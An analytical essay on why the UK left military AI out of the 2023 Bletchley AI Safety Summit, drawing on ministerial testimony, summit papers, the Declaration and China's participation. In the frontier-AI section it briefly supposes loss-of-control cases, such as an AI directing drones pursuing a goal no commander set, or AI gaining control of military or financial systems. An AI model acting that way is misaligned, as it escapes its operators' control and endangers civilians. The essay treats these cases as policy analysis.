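# Why the UK government kept military AI out of the 2023 Bletchley AI Safety Summit

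## The summit and the record of the exclusion

The UK government held the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre in Buckinghamshire. The summit dealt with the dangers of the most advanced AI models and left out military AI, meaning any use of AI by armed forces, from logistics to weapons. The exclusion is on record because a defence minister, James Cartlidge, mentioned it to a House of Lords committee eight weeks beforehand. He gave no reason, and neither do the government's main summit documents. An explanation has to draw on what ministers said the summit was about, how they defended the invitation to China, and where else the UK was already discussing military AI.

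### The summit

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak decided in the summer of 2023 to hold the summit. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) led the work under its Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan. Sunak also appointed Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a civil servant then on leave at a university, as representatives to deal with other governments and the AI companies. In a written answer before the summit, republished on the website Parallel Parliament, DSIT said officials were preparing the event in DSIT, the Foreign Office and the diplomatic network. The list does not include the Ministry of Defence (MOD), but DSIT did not present it as complete.

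Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union attended the summit, along with AI companies, academics and civil society groups. The organisers limited attendance to around 100 people. The United States, China, India, Ukraine and Israel took part, but Russia did not. Ukraine and Israel were both at war at the time.

Donelan set out the results a week later in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of AI, and backed a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. AI companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and the UK launched an AI Safety Institute to do some of that testing. South Korea and France agreed to host the next two summits. None of this had legal force. When an MP asked Clifford whether the Declaration was binding, he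 called it a communiqué and said it was not a treaty, according to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023).

The summit did address security. Clifford told the same committee that Sunak had chaired a second-day session on security co-operation for "like-minded" countries only. He also said that government testing would involve national security bodies, because companies do not know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats. DSIT's Frontier AI Taskforce, which prepared demonstrations for the summit, had the director of GCHQ (the UK's signals intelligence agency) and the deputy national security adviser on its advisory board. None of the seven advisers Donelan named in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) held a post at the MOD. These arrangements suggest that the government was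 willing to discuss AI as a threat to national security and excluded only its use by armed forces.

### From the objectives to the opening day

On 4 September 2023 the UK government announced five objectives. It wanted the participants to:

- reach a shared view of the risks of frontier AI, its term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day;
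- set up a process for countries to keep working together;
- work out what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer;
- find subjects for joint research, including the evaluation of models;
- show what good safe AI could do.

The announcement does not mention defence, either as a topic for the summit or as a subject excluded from it. Clifford and Black began their talks with other countries that week.

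Three days later Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, gave evidence to the Lords committee on AI in weapon systems. He brought Paul Lincoln, the MOD's Second Permanent Secretary, and Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, the deputy commander of UK Strategic Command. The transcript is the AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023).

Cartlidge made the first remark at Question 175. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, doubted the MOD's claim that it could treat AI like any other new technology, and asked whether AI in weapons raised ethical problems of its own. Cartlidge agreed that it did. He said that the government recognised the public's anxiety about AI and that this was why Sunak would hold a summit in the autumn, but added that "defence will not be included in that". He then described the summit as an important sign of the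 government's commitment to public confidence.

A little later, at Question 181, Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, asked Cartlidge directly whether the UK would make autonomous weapons "a significant strand of the planned summit on AI safety". (Autonomous weapons, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action.) This came at the end of a long question about talks at the United Nations, and Cartlidge replied about those talks and other forums without returning to the summit.

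The second remark came at Question 190, the last of the session, when Clement-Jones asked how the MOD knew what the public would accept. Cartlidge again cited the Prime Minister's summit, "albeit that it does not include defence", as a statement of intent. In the same sentence he then mentioned "the AI safety summit" as though it were a second event. That may be a slip of the tongue, but it does not sound like an agreed line. Clement-Jones replied that there could be a good case for more domestic discussion of defence AI. Cartlidge answered that DSIT led on AI across government and that the MOD had its own defence AI strategy. This is probably the closest he came to giving a reason for the exclusion, though he was replying to a different point.

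In British government usage, "defence" can mean the subject or the department, so Cartlidge could have meant that military AI was not on the agenda, that the MOD had no part in the summit, or both. Clement-Jones evidently took him to mean the subject, and Cartlidge did not correct him.

DSIT published its account of the summit's scope on 25 September, 18 days after Cartlidge spoke, so that document cannot have been his source for the exclusion. Either colleagues had told him, or he had inferred it from the objectives. He also spoke in the first week of formal talks with other countries, which makes it less likely that a foreign government had demanded the exclusion in those talks as a condition of attending, although British officials could have anticipated such a demand.

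The later documents neither repeat his statement nor contradict it. Donelan restated the five objectives to Parliament on 19 September and did not mention defence. DSIT's scope document, *AI Safety Summit* (2023) (dated from its UK government web page), emphasises misuse and loss of control. It neither includes defence nor expressly excludes it, so someone who had read only that text would not have known that military AI was excluded.

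In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak (2023) said that AI could help people build chemical or biological weapons and that terrorists and criminals could exploit it. He also defended his invitation to China. He mentioned weapons only as things that someone might make with the help of AI, and did not discuss what British or foreign armies were doing with the technology. The UK government's accompanying press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, described the misuse on the agenda as misuse by non-state actors, a category that excludes armed forces.

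The sessions at Bletchley followed the same lines. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* included separate roundtables on misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries, 1 November* (2023), the misuse session dealt with threats to biosecurity and cybersecurity.

### The text of the Bletchley Declaration

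*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) does not contain the words "military", "defence", "weapon" or "armed conflict". "Peace" appears once, in the opening sentence, among the things that AI might enhance. "Security" appears only in "food security" and as part of "cybersecurity". The signatories list areas of daily life where AI is already used, such as housing, transport, health and justice, and all of them are civilian. In frontier AI, the fields that worry them most are cybersecurity and biotechnology.

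The Bletchley Declaration has no clause exempting armed forces, and some of its wording is broad enough to cover them. In the first paragraph, the signatories affirm that AI should be "designed, developed, deployed, and used" safely and responsibly, without limiting who the user is. Their definition of frontier AI depends on what a model can do, so a general-purpose model meets it whether the model is used in a bank or drafts plans for an army headquarters.

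It is harder to say whether the definition covers military narrow AI, meaning AI built for one task or a small set of tasks. The definition includes "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm and whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Cartlidge had told the Lords committee about Spotter, an MOD project on image recognition, and Copinger-Symes had explained how the armed forces might train software to pick out an enemy tank in any landscape. Such software can clearly contribute to harm, but it is almost impossible to say whether it "matches" a leading general-purpose model, because the Declaration contains no test for comparing the two.

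Of the two main risks in the text, misuse and loss of control, the second applies more clearly to military AI. A government that uses AI in a war it considers lawful will not accept that this is "misuse", and the signatories did not define the word. But a system that departs from its operator's intentions is a problem whoever the operator is, and a worse one if the system is armed.

Even on the widest reading, the Declaration would change little for armed forces. The signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks, to develop policies that may differ with national circumstances, and to support a research network. They also said that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. None of these commitments restricts a weapon or how a commander may use it. The Declaration is therefore consistent with what Cartlidge had said,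 but it does not independently prove it, because 28 governments can leave a subject out of a short communiqué without having agreed to exclude it.

### What other officials said

The direct record consists of two passing remarks made on one morning by one minister, whose department was not running the summit. The speech, ministerial statements and summit documents described above contain no equivalent statement from DSIT or Downing Street, and nothing on the subject from Clifford or Black. The written answers add little. Paul Scully, a junior DSIT minister, wrote in July that the countries would agree measures to evaluate and monitor "the most significant risks" from the newest AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). That phrase could include or exclude military AI. In the undated answer about preparations, DSIT said that work on the summit's exact scope was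 continuing.

Officials had good opportunities to explain the exclusion in the week after the summit. On 8 November the chair of the Commons science committee asked Clifford what "safety" had meant at Bletchley. Clifford gave a broad answer covering misuse, bias, discrimination, electoral interference and misinformation. He did not list military AI among the subjects or among those the organisers had set aside.

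Donelan took questions from the whole Commons the next day, and Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records the exchanges. MPs complained about several absences, and she explained each one. She said the creative industries were absent because the summit lasted only two days and concentrated on frontier AI, and the Scottish and Welsh governments because AI is not a devolved matter. No MP asked her why defence was missing. Stephen Doughty, a Labour member, came closest when he asked for an assurance that the government was urgently assessing how hostile states were using AI for military and other purposes. Donelan replied that misuse had been one of three "pillars of risk" at the summit, and that AI could amplify existing dangers such as biochemical warfare. She did not tell him that the military use of AI had been outside the summit's scope, and her answer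 could easily have given listeners the impression that it had been discussed.

The thin record leaves the motive for the exclusion less certain than the exclusion itself. Cartlidge, a serving minister, described the exclusion twice in evidence to Parliament, and neither the senior official nor the general beside him objected. What is known of the agenda supports his account. Outside observers later described the summit in similar terms. *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, Boulanin's chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, called it a space for states to discuss the challenges of "civilian AI". The word "civilian" is Boulanin's and does not appear in the Declaration.

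When the Lords debated their committee's report in April 2024, Baroness Hodgson, a member of the committee, said she understood that weapon systems "were not part of the conversation" at Bletchley and hoped that later summits would include them (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024). She had attended the September session at which Cartlidge gave evidence, so her understanding may have come from him.

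## The argument from frontier AI: misuse and loss of control came first

The government's focus on frontier AI is the best documented of the possible reasons for leaving defence out of Bletchley, though no official on record used it to explain that omission. DSIT set out this focus in its scope document in late September, and Clifford defended it to MPs after the summit. The argument was that a short meeting should prioritise the newest dangers, which other bodies were not yet handling.

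### How DSIT narrowed the subject

In its scope document, DSIT defined AI safety very broadly, as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, to individuals, organisations or nations. A weapon that hit the wrong building because of an AI error would be a safety problem under that definition. If the document excludes military AI at all, it does so later, where it narrows its focus.

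DSIT first chose to focus on frontier AI because models many times more powerful might appear soon, even their builders found their capabilities hard to predict, and a wide range of people, some of them hostile, would be able to use them. Clifford told the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured training cost of about $60 million, and that he expected the models of 2024 to have had 10 to 100 times that investment. According to Clifford, Sunak thought in the summer before the summit that this was "the calm before the storm".

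DSIT then chose two risks, misuse and loss of control. Its examples of misuse were a "bad actor" using AI to help carry out a biological or cyber attack, develop dangerous technologies, or interfere in critical systems. Loss of control could come from advanced systems that people would want to keep in line with their values and intentions. DSIT also said countries urgently needed to discuss, among other things, how to "combat misuse of models by non-state actors". The PDF edition, the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), has the same wording.

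DSIT then left misinformation, bias and mass automation to existing international processes and national policy, which it considered the best place to address them. It wanted the summit to complement that work without duplicating it. It named the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, but no forum on military AI. DSIT applied the rule against duplication only to these wider societal risks, so extending it to defence is an inference.

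Finally, DSIT wanted the summit to be a "small and focused discussion" of around 100 participants over two days. To bring in more people, it arranged four official events beforehand with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the industry body techUK and the Royal Society. None had a military theme. DSIT mentioned that other departments held their own AI events, but did not say which.

### Where military AI fell

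This reasoning leaves out much of military AI. Most of what armed forces used in 2023 was narrow, like the image recognition software that Cartlidge and Copinger-Symes had described to the Lords. And a government's use of AI in a war, even an unjust one, is not misuse by a non-state actor.

The point about narrow AI is weaker than it looks, because DSIT included some narrow systems. It wrote that some of them could have dangerous capabilities, and that nobody could know how narrow or general the riskiest systems of the future would be. A diagram of the summit's scope, which also appears in the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, sorts AI into four groups. Frontier AI and "narrow AI with dangerous capabilities" are in scope, with a bioengineering model as the example of the second. Low-risk narrow systems and general models below the frontier are out of scope. Software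 that selects targets for a weapon is narrow but hard to call low-risk, so going by the diagram alone, it belongs in the same group as the bioengineering model.

One possible reason for treating bioengineering tools and targeting systems differently is that anyone can download an open bioengineering tool, while a targeting system normally stays with the army that bought it. But that reason concerns who has access to a system, not how general or advanced it is.

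Armed forces can also adopt frontier models. The discussion paper listed abilities with obvious military uses, including summarising long documents, writing code and directing robots. UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights unintended risks to national security in generative AI* reports that an Alan Turing Institute study listed connecting pretrained models to physical weapons systems as a malicious use of generative AI. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warned that the open release of highly capable general-purpose models could affect how countries compete in military technology.

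### One model, two users

Suppose a company releases a general-purpose frontier model, and a terrorist group asks it how to make a chemical weapon. DSIT had this case in mind, where the model is advanced and the bad actor does not work for a state. The summit could also offer a remedy, since companies and governments could test the model for this kind of help before its release and strengthen its safeguards.

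Suppose that an army's planning staff use the same model to summarise intelligence reports and draft options for an air strike. The model invents a detail, the planners trust it, and civilians die. This is neither misuse nor loss of control. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a paper by the UK Government Office for Science, has categories that fit this case quite well, including poor performance by a model in its intended use and overreliance on AI. So government scientists had recognised this type of failure, but it was not one of the two risks the summit would concentrate on.

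If a hostile government's weapons laboratory asks an AI model about chemical weapons, "bad actor" covers it but "non-state actors" does not. Outside organisations interpreted the summit's scope differently. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, included "rogue nations" among the bad actors in its recommendations for the summit. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the misuse under discussion as "primarily among non-state actors".

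If the army instead lets the model direct drones, and the model pursues a goal that no commander set, that is loss of control. DSIT set no condition on who the operator had to be, so although misuse depended on the user, the document does not distinguish between civilian and military systems for loss of control.

Clifford's account of testing leaves a similar gap. He told the committee that governments should be able to test a model in whatever form the public would get it, including one that users can fine-tune (train further on their own data). A private version that an army had fine-tuned on secret data would never reach the public, so his rule would not cover it. He also argued that safety work should happen "at the model layer", so that small firms could rely on a model someone else had checked. An army that bought the model would benefit from those checks too, but would learn little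 from them about how the model performs in planning an air strike.

### Weapons and war in the pre-summit papers

The government published three papers on risk shortly before the summit. The main one, a discussion paper on capabilities and risks, is good evidence of what the organisers thought participants should read, though the government said on the release page that the paper was not government policy.

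In the paper's chapter on misuse, the weapons are ones that bad actors might design with the help of AI, mainly biological and chemical weapons. According to the paper, experts disagreed about the size of the biological risk, and laboratory work remained a serious barrier. The chapter on loss of control comes closer to military AI. People might hand over important decisions to AI for economic and "geopolitical" reasons, but the outcome would be catastrophic only if AI systems were given, or gained, control over something with a large impact, "such as military or financial systems". The UK government called the whole scenario hypothetical and hotly disputed.

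That passage is a problem for the frontier argument because loss of control was one of the summit's two main risks, and the paper gave military systems as one of two examples of how it could become catastrophic. A discussion of that risk is incomplete if it leaves out armed forces' decisions about what to connect to AI.

The Government Office for Science made the same point in Annex A, which is also marked as not a statement of policy. It wrote that a model could threaten humanity's existence only if it had some control over, for example, "weapons or financial systems", and that the harm might come indirectly, through a conflict that AI actions had caused. In one of its five scenarios for 2030, terrorists try to develop bioweapons with openly available AI agents, and cyber incidents contribute to conflicts between blocs of countries. In another, "malicious state and non-state actors" clone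 voices and faces for espionage and political interference, whereas DSIT had confined misuse to non-state groups. None of the five scenarios covers an army's own use of AI.

The acknowledgements in Annex A list MOD officials among the contributors, alongside officials from more than a dozen other public bodies. The MOD therefore had some part in the summit's preparatory work, though what its officials contributed is not recorded. If Cartlidge meant that his department had no involvement, he was wrong. He more likely meant that the summit did not cover military AI.

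The third paper, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, excludes military AI most clearly. It drew partly on intelligence assessments. The notes on scope state that the assessment "does not consider military risks relating to Generative AI", and the first numbered paragraph repeats the exclusion. That paragraph also comes close to giving a reason, stating that the technology was so broad, and its implications so hard to assess, that the government had restricted the analysis to key risks and the period up to 2025.

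This is the closest thing in the summit papers to a written version of Cartlidge's remark, though it sets the scope of one assessment, not of the summit. The rest of the paper is consistent with that scope. It defines safety and security as the protection, wellbeing and autonomy of "civil society and the population". Its entry on weapons concerns instructions for "non-state violent actors". According to the paper, terrorists' dependence on physical supply chains would almost certainly continue to hold back sophisticated attacks.

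The exclusion also suggests that military AI was not absent simply because it was narrow. Generative AI includes the large language models that DSIT placed at the frontier, and officials would have had little reason to exclude the military risks of these models, twice, if they had thought there were none.

### The roundtables and Doughty's question

The published summaries of the two days mention weapons once, in the session on misuse. Participants in that session, which Canada's innovation minister chaired, concluded that the latest models made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated bad actors to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Participants in the session on loss of control, under Singapore's communications minister, concluded that people should not hand some decisions to an AI system.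 The decision to kill someone is an obvious candidate, but the summary gives no examples. The UK government's summaries of the second day cover disinformation, elections, skills and the benefits of AI, and do not mention war or armed forces. The summaries give only a few points per session, so they cannot show that nobody brought up military AI.

The summit's scope was flexible. One first-day roundtable dealt with crime, election disruption and global inequality, and a session chaired by Donelan on the second day covered deepfakes in elections. Clifford told MPs about a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed to be working class. DSIT had said other processes could best handle these kinds of societal risk, but the summit still discussed them, including bias and disinformation.

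On 9 November, Doughty asked a Commons question about hostile states. His concerns, as Parallel Parliament records, ranged from information, cyber and hybrid warfare to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Donelan classed all of these as misuse, one of her three pillars of risk. She was probably referring to the chair's statement, in which the UK government listed misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as particularly pressing. On biochemical threats, she added that ministers had "talked about that internationally" and were working on it at home.

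Donelan's answer does not fit the published agenda very well. Doughty had asked about states, but the government had described the misuse it would discuss as the work of non-state actors. The private talks may have gone further than the agenda, but "less sophisticated bad actors" is an odd description of a state weapons programme. It seems more likely that Donelan answered a question about hostile states by describing work on terrorists and criminals.

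### The charge of narrowness

Critics attacked the summit's focus on frontier AI within hours of the scope document's release. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quoted several of them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, said the summit risked overlooking many other important harms. Jack Stilgoe of University College London suggested prioritising electoral misinformation, deepfake abuse, labour rights, privacy and the interests of artists and other creators instead. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute had complained in July that "frontier model" was a moving target that let existing models escape regulation. The magazine traced the term to an OpenAI paper published that month, and reported a suspicion that AI companies liked it because it kept existing models unregulated.

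The government had already said in the scope document that these risks mattered but that other venues were dealing with them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, answered that one of those venues, the white paper on AI regulation, "makes no regulatory changes". After the summit, Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official who gave evidence with Clifford, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that press reports had "massively oversold" the split between people worried about present harms and people worried about existential ones.

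None of the critics the magazine quoted raised military AI, so the government did not have to defend leaving it out in this dispute. If they had, DSIT would have had to change its reply, because it could point to societal risks on the Bletchley programme but had no equivalent session on defence.

### Did the focus require the exclusion?

The focus on frontier AI probably did not require the summit to exclude military AI. The organisers could have held one session on what happens when armed forces connect frontier models to command systems or weapons. The topic would have met DSIT's definition of frontier AI and come under loss of control, and two of the government's own papers had already mentioned the danger. It is also not unusual to consider military AI alongside misuse and loss of control. RAND's *Strategic competition in the age of AI* lists among its concerns new weapons in the hands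 of non-state groups, escalation between states, the stability of nuclear deterrence and the possible dangers of artificial general intelligence.

The emphasis on non-state actors did most to keep out a session on military AI, and the frontier argument only partly supports that emphasis. States could build terrible weapons long before AI, so a public model adds most to the abilities of people who previously could not. That is a good reason to put terrorists first. In *What does the future of AI look like?*, Clifford likewise describes misuse and loss of control as the areas of "biggest potential risk". That ranking can justify giving defence less time than bioterrorism, but leaving defence out entirely requires a further reason.

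The focus on frontier AI made it easy to omit military AI. The summit had two days, about 100 places and several technology ministers attending, so DSIT could leave out armed forces without explicitly excluding them.

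## The argument from China's attendance: a civilian agenda that rivals could accept

China's attendance could be a further reason the UK kept military AI off the agenda. Sunak wanted the leading AI powers to attend, and the two largest, the United States and China, were military rivals. Neither was likely to discuss its own military AI in front of the other, but both had reason to fear a terrorist with a bioweapon or a model that nobody could control. If the summit kept to those dangers, both could attend and sign the same text.

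Ministers often said publicly that China had to attend, but no one in government is known to have given this as the reason for leaving out defence.

### The decision to invite China

In September 2023, the Financial Times reported that the government had initially described the summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries". Ministers confirmed that month that they had invited China. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told the newspaper that the UK was still "working through" how China would take part. He did not think meaningful multilateralism was possible without China. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, said it was no use pretending that China would stay out of AI.

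In his speech of 26 October, Sunak said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. He acknowledged that some people wanted China excluded, but said inviting it was right, if perhaps not easy. Donelan defended the invitation at more length in the Commons on 9 November, as Parallel Parliament records. She said a "substantive conversation about AI" had to involve the leading AI nations and that China was second in the world. She told MPs that China had come, signed and agreed to continue the work, all of which sceptics had predicted it would not do. She did not dismiss the sceptics' "very real concerns and grievances" about China, but said the government had to do what would keep the British people safe.

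Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, said in UKTN's *Conservative AI boss on safety summit aims and risk of snubbing China* (2023) that leaving China out could produce a "bipolar world" in the handling of frontier risks, which would endanger everyone. Some outside experts also supported including China. GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* argued that China would more readily adopt rules it had helped to write, and that inviting it to a later summit instead might achieve much less, though the experts consulted were not unanimous.

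China was one of nine countries at Bletchley that, by CSIS's count, did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, where much of the earlier international discussion of AI had taken place. The others were Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. The organisers therefore needed an agenda that suited many governments besides those of the United States and China.

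### Who connected China with defence

On 21 August 2023, 17 days before Cartlidge told the Lords that the summit would not include defence, Darren Jones wrote in a UKTN opinion piece, *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety*, that China ought to attend and that, if it did, "the military aspect will be off the agenda". Jones was then an opposition Labour MP and chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee. He expected tension between China and the United States, and the importance of arms manufacturing to the British economy, to make the subject too difficult. If China stayed away, he thought there would probably be some discussion of military AI, but an inconclusive one. He saw little hope of global consensus in any case, since United Nations talks on autonomous weapons had stalled, at times because the UK had blocked them.

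Jones correctly predicted the agenda, but he did not claim to know what ministers were thinking. DSIT was still refusing to say whom it would invite, according to UKTN's *China should be at UK’s AI summit, says Labour’s Darren Jones* (2023). His point about arms manufacturing also has little to do with China, since a government protecting its arms industry might avoid the subject whoever attended.

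No minister, official or organiser is known to have made the same link, at the time or since. Camrose came closest. Shortly before the summit, Liz Truss, the previous prime minister, wrote to Sunak asking him to reconsider China's invitation. Camrose then told City A.M. that the talks were about safety and "absolutely not" about innovations in AI, which Britain would not want to share "with anybody but our allies". Military AI is an obvious example of something to keep among allies, but he did not mention it. He was distinguishing safety from new technology, and the safety of military systems could count as either.

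Clifford, who had dealt with the Chinese government, explained the decision twice. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it had felt important to find some common ground with China, and that the organisers "obviously" had to keep the Declaration relatively high-level. Some months later, in the ChinaTalk interview *Matt Clifford*, he said the government had decided early on that talks on governing AI would not be credible unless it at least invited China. The organisers had expected the global part of the agreement to be "thin", with a thicker layer of co-operation among Western countries. He did not say in either account that they had left defence out to get China's signature.

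The interview is still useful evidence of what British officials expected. In Beijing, Clifford found that he was "pushing on an open door", probably more so than anyone on the team had expected. Researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI presented a list of risks much like the Western one, including AI systems that copy themselves and AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. So China may not have needed military AI kept off the agenda, but officials who expected a harder negotiation could have kept it off anyway. Clifford arrived at DSIT only about a week before Cartlidge spoke, so there was little time for anyone to have learned how willing China was.

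Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day of the summit. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he called the invitation to China "a very big call" and presumed that Sunak had obtained American consent. He also mentioned human control of military AI as a problem quite separate from disinformation or disruption to jobs, but did not connect it with China.

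Of the arguments made after the summit, the closest to Jones's concerns cybersecurity. Michael Frank of CSIS noticed that the discussion of cyber threats seemed to cover only non-state actors, whereas many people working on AI and cybersecurity in Washington worried mainly about China. He wrote that it would be "incongruous" for the hosts to invite China in an effort to get past strategic competition and then let the meeting become an argument between rivals. He expected agreement on biosecurity to be much easier because a treaty already bans biological weapons. No such treaty covered military AI, so Frank's reasoning applies at least as well there, although he did not extend it that far.

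### The military text that China had already endorsed

China had endorsed a text on military AI less than nine months before Bletchley. At the first REAIM summit, held in The Hague in February 2023 to discuss responsible military uses of AI, 57 countries supported a joint call to action. The list published by the Government of the Netherlands (2023) includes China, the United States and the UK. The subject alone therefore did not stop China from endorsing a joint text, or the United States from endorsing one alongside China.

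The call to action they signed, REAIM (2023), was very general and did not contain the word "weapon". The endorsers promised to work to ensure that "humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions made with military AI. They stressed safeguards and human oversight, and invited states to write national strategies. They also recognised that adopting AI too slowly could put a country at a military disadvantage, and that adopting it too early could cause accidental harm.

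Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* described the REAIM call as "relatively unspecific" about concrete measures and cautious in its commitments. At the same meeting, the United States presented its own, more demanding declaration with 12 guidelines, but it was unclear whether Washington would seek agreement with China on them. The Reuters report *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, published in the South China Morning Post, described the call as "modest" and noted that China recommended working through the United Nations. Chinese officials might therefore have questioned whether a British summit was the place to discuss military AI, even if they could accept the wording.

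But the Bletchley Declaration was just as general and no more binding. The organisers could have borrowed a sentence on human responsibility from the call to action, and China would have had some difficulty objecting to words it had already endorsed.

Other guests might have been harder to persuade than China. Of the nine countries that CSIS listed, only China and Rwanda appear on the Dutch list of endorsers. India and Israel, also at Bletchley, are missing from it too, and Just Security reports that India attended the meeting in The Hague but did not endorse the call. At least nine governments at Bletchley had therefore not supported even this modest text. If the organisers feared that a sentence on military AI would lose them signatures, there were more obvious countries to worry about than China.

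China's endorsement in 2023 did not guarantee that it would sign a more specific text. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that a year later China declined to sign the document from the second REAIM summit, which said that humans should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, by the Georgetown University analyst Lauren Kahn, describes both the United States and China as seeming increasingly detached from the process by the third summit, in Spain. British officials could not have known this in 2023, but they could see that the first text required little of the states that endorsed it.

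### Sessions without China

Even if officials thought they could not discuss defence with China in the room, they could have done so in sessions that excluded it. On the first day of the summit, Dowden told Bloomberg TV that like-minded countries would work together in some sessions, so "it might not be appropriate for China to join". Reuters reported the remark in *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* on 3 November 2023, after China's absence from the second day's public events had raised questions.

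Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that China was fully included on the first day and joined a ministerial track on the second. That track ran alongside Sunak's session for like-minded participants, which dealt with "quite intrusive" testing of AI models. Clifford said it was "never going to be appropriate" to discuss this with China, mainly because Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets, but also because the UK had no broad security co-operation with Beijing. He insisted that this had been the plan from early on and that China had not refused to sign anything.

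When the organisers did not want to discuss a subject with China, they held a separate session without it. They could have discussed the military use of frontier models in the same way, without Beijing's agreement. China's attendance is a plausible reason for keeping defence out of the sessions China joined, but it does not explain why defence was also missing from the closed session.

A closed session on defence, however, would have been more awkward than one on testing. The hosts could tell their Chinese guests that the testing session concerned companies that did not operate in China. They would have struggled to explain as politely a meeting of American allies about military AI, where China would have been an obvious topic.

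### Opposition at home and ten weeks to prepare

Sunak also faced critics in his own party. News broke in September that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China, and Conservative MPs attacked the whole policy of engagement. The government had banned the Chinese company Huawei from 5G networks and blocked a Chinese-owned firm's purchase of a British chip factory, both on national security grounds. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) said the invitation might look inconsistent with the UK's stance, but that there were reasons to invite China. The South China Morning Post quoted Truss as writing that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit. According to Reuters, some British lawmakers questioned whether a country that the West regards as a military threat belonged in meetings about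 sensitive technology.

Those critics would have had a much better case if the agenda had included military AI. Camrose could assure them that Britain was sharing nothing of value, but only because the summit kept to safety. I find this version of the China argument more convincing than the one Jones gave, because it works even if neither Beijing nor Washington objected, as long as the prime minister wanted to avoid a worse row at home. It is still an inference, and since Truss wrote her letter weeks after Cartlidge had spoken, it also assumes that ministers foresaw the criticism.

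Time was also short. Clifford told ChinaTalk that he worked on the summit for only ten weeks. The Dutch government had announced the first REAIM summit in 2022 and, according to Just Security, consulted states region by region, met companies and held an expert workshop before proposing the call to action. The British organisers had to agree a definition of frontier AI with 27 other countries, and Clifford said this was contentious at the start. A clause on military AI would probably have brought defence ministries into the negotiation, and any government that disliked the clause could have held up the rest of the text.

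Lack of time is a better reason for leaving military AI out of the Declaration than for leaving it out of the roundtables, because the roundtables produced only chairs' summaries, which no government had to sign.

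## The argument from existing defence forums, and the critics' reply

By September 2023 the UK was already discussing military AI in several international forums, so the summit's organisers could reasonably have decided that the subject did not need another. Boulanin reports that observers saw the summit's civilian focus as an effort to avoid repeating or competing with existing processes, including the United Nations talks on military AI. He does not name the observers, and no British official seems to have given this reason publicly. DSIT did say it wanted to avoid duplication, but the forums it listed were civilian.

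How good the argument is depends on what the defence forums could actually do.

### The forums in 2023

By 2023, governments had been discussing autonomous weapons for about ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty. A UN Group of Governmental Experts had led this work since 2017. It could propose new rules, including a binding protocol to the treaty, but only by consensus, so any one state could block a proposal. It also dealt only with autonomous weapons, and not with other military uses of AI, such as an army using a language model to plan operations or manage supplies.

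The group met for ten days in March and May 2023. Its Brazilian chair drafted a report that would have banned some autonomous weapons and restricted the rest. Most states liked the approach, but little of the detail survived. The group agreed that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), a rule Boulanin calls "rather tautological". Russia and India opposed much of the text on accountability.

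The UK also helped to weaken the draft. With the United States, it argued against requiring these weapons to be predictable, explainable and traceable, and against requiring that users be able to interrupt them where feasible. Both governments said existing law did not require this, although both had adopted similar principles for their own forces.

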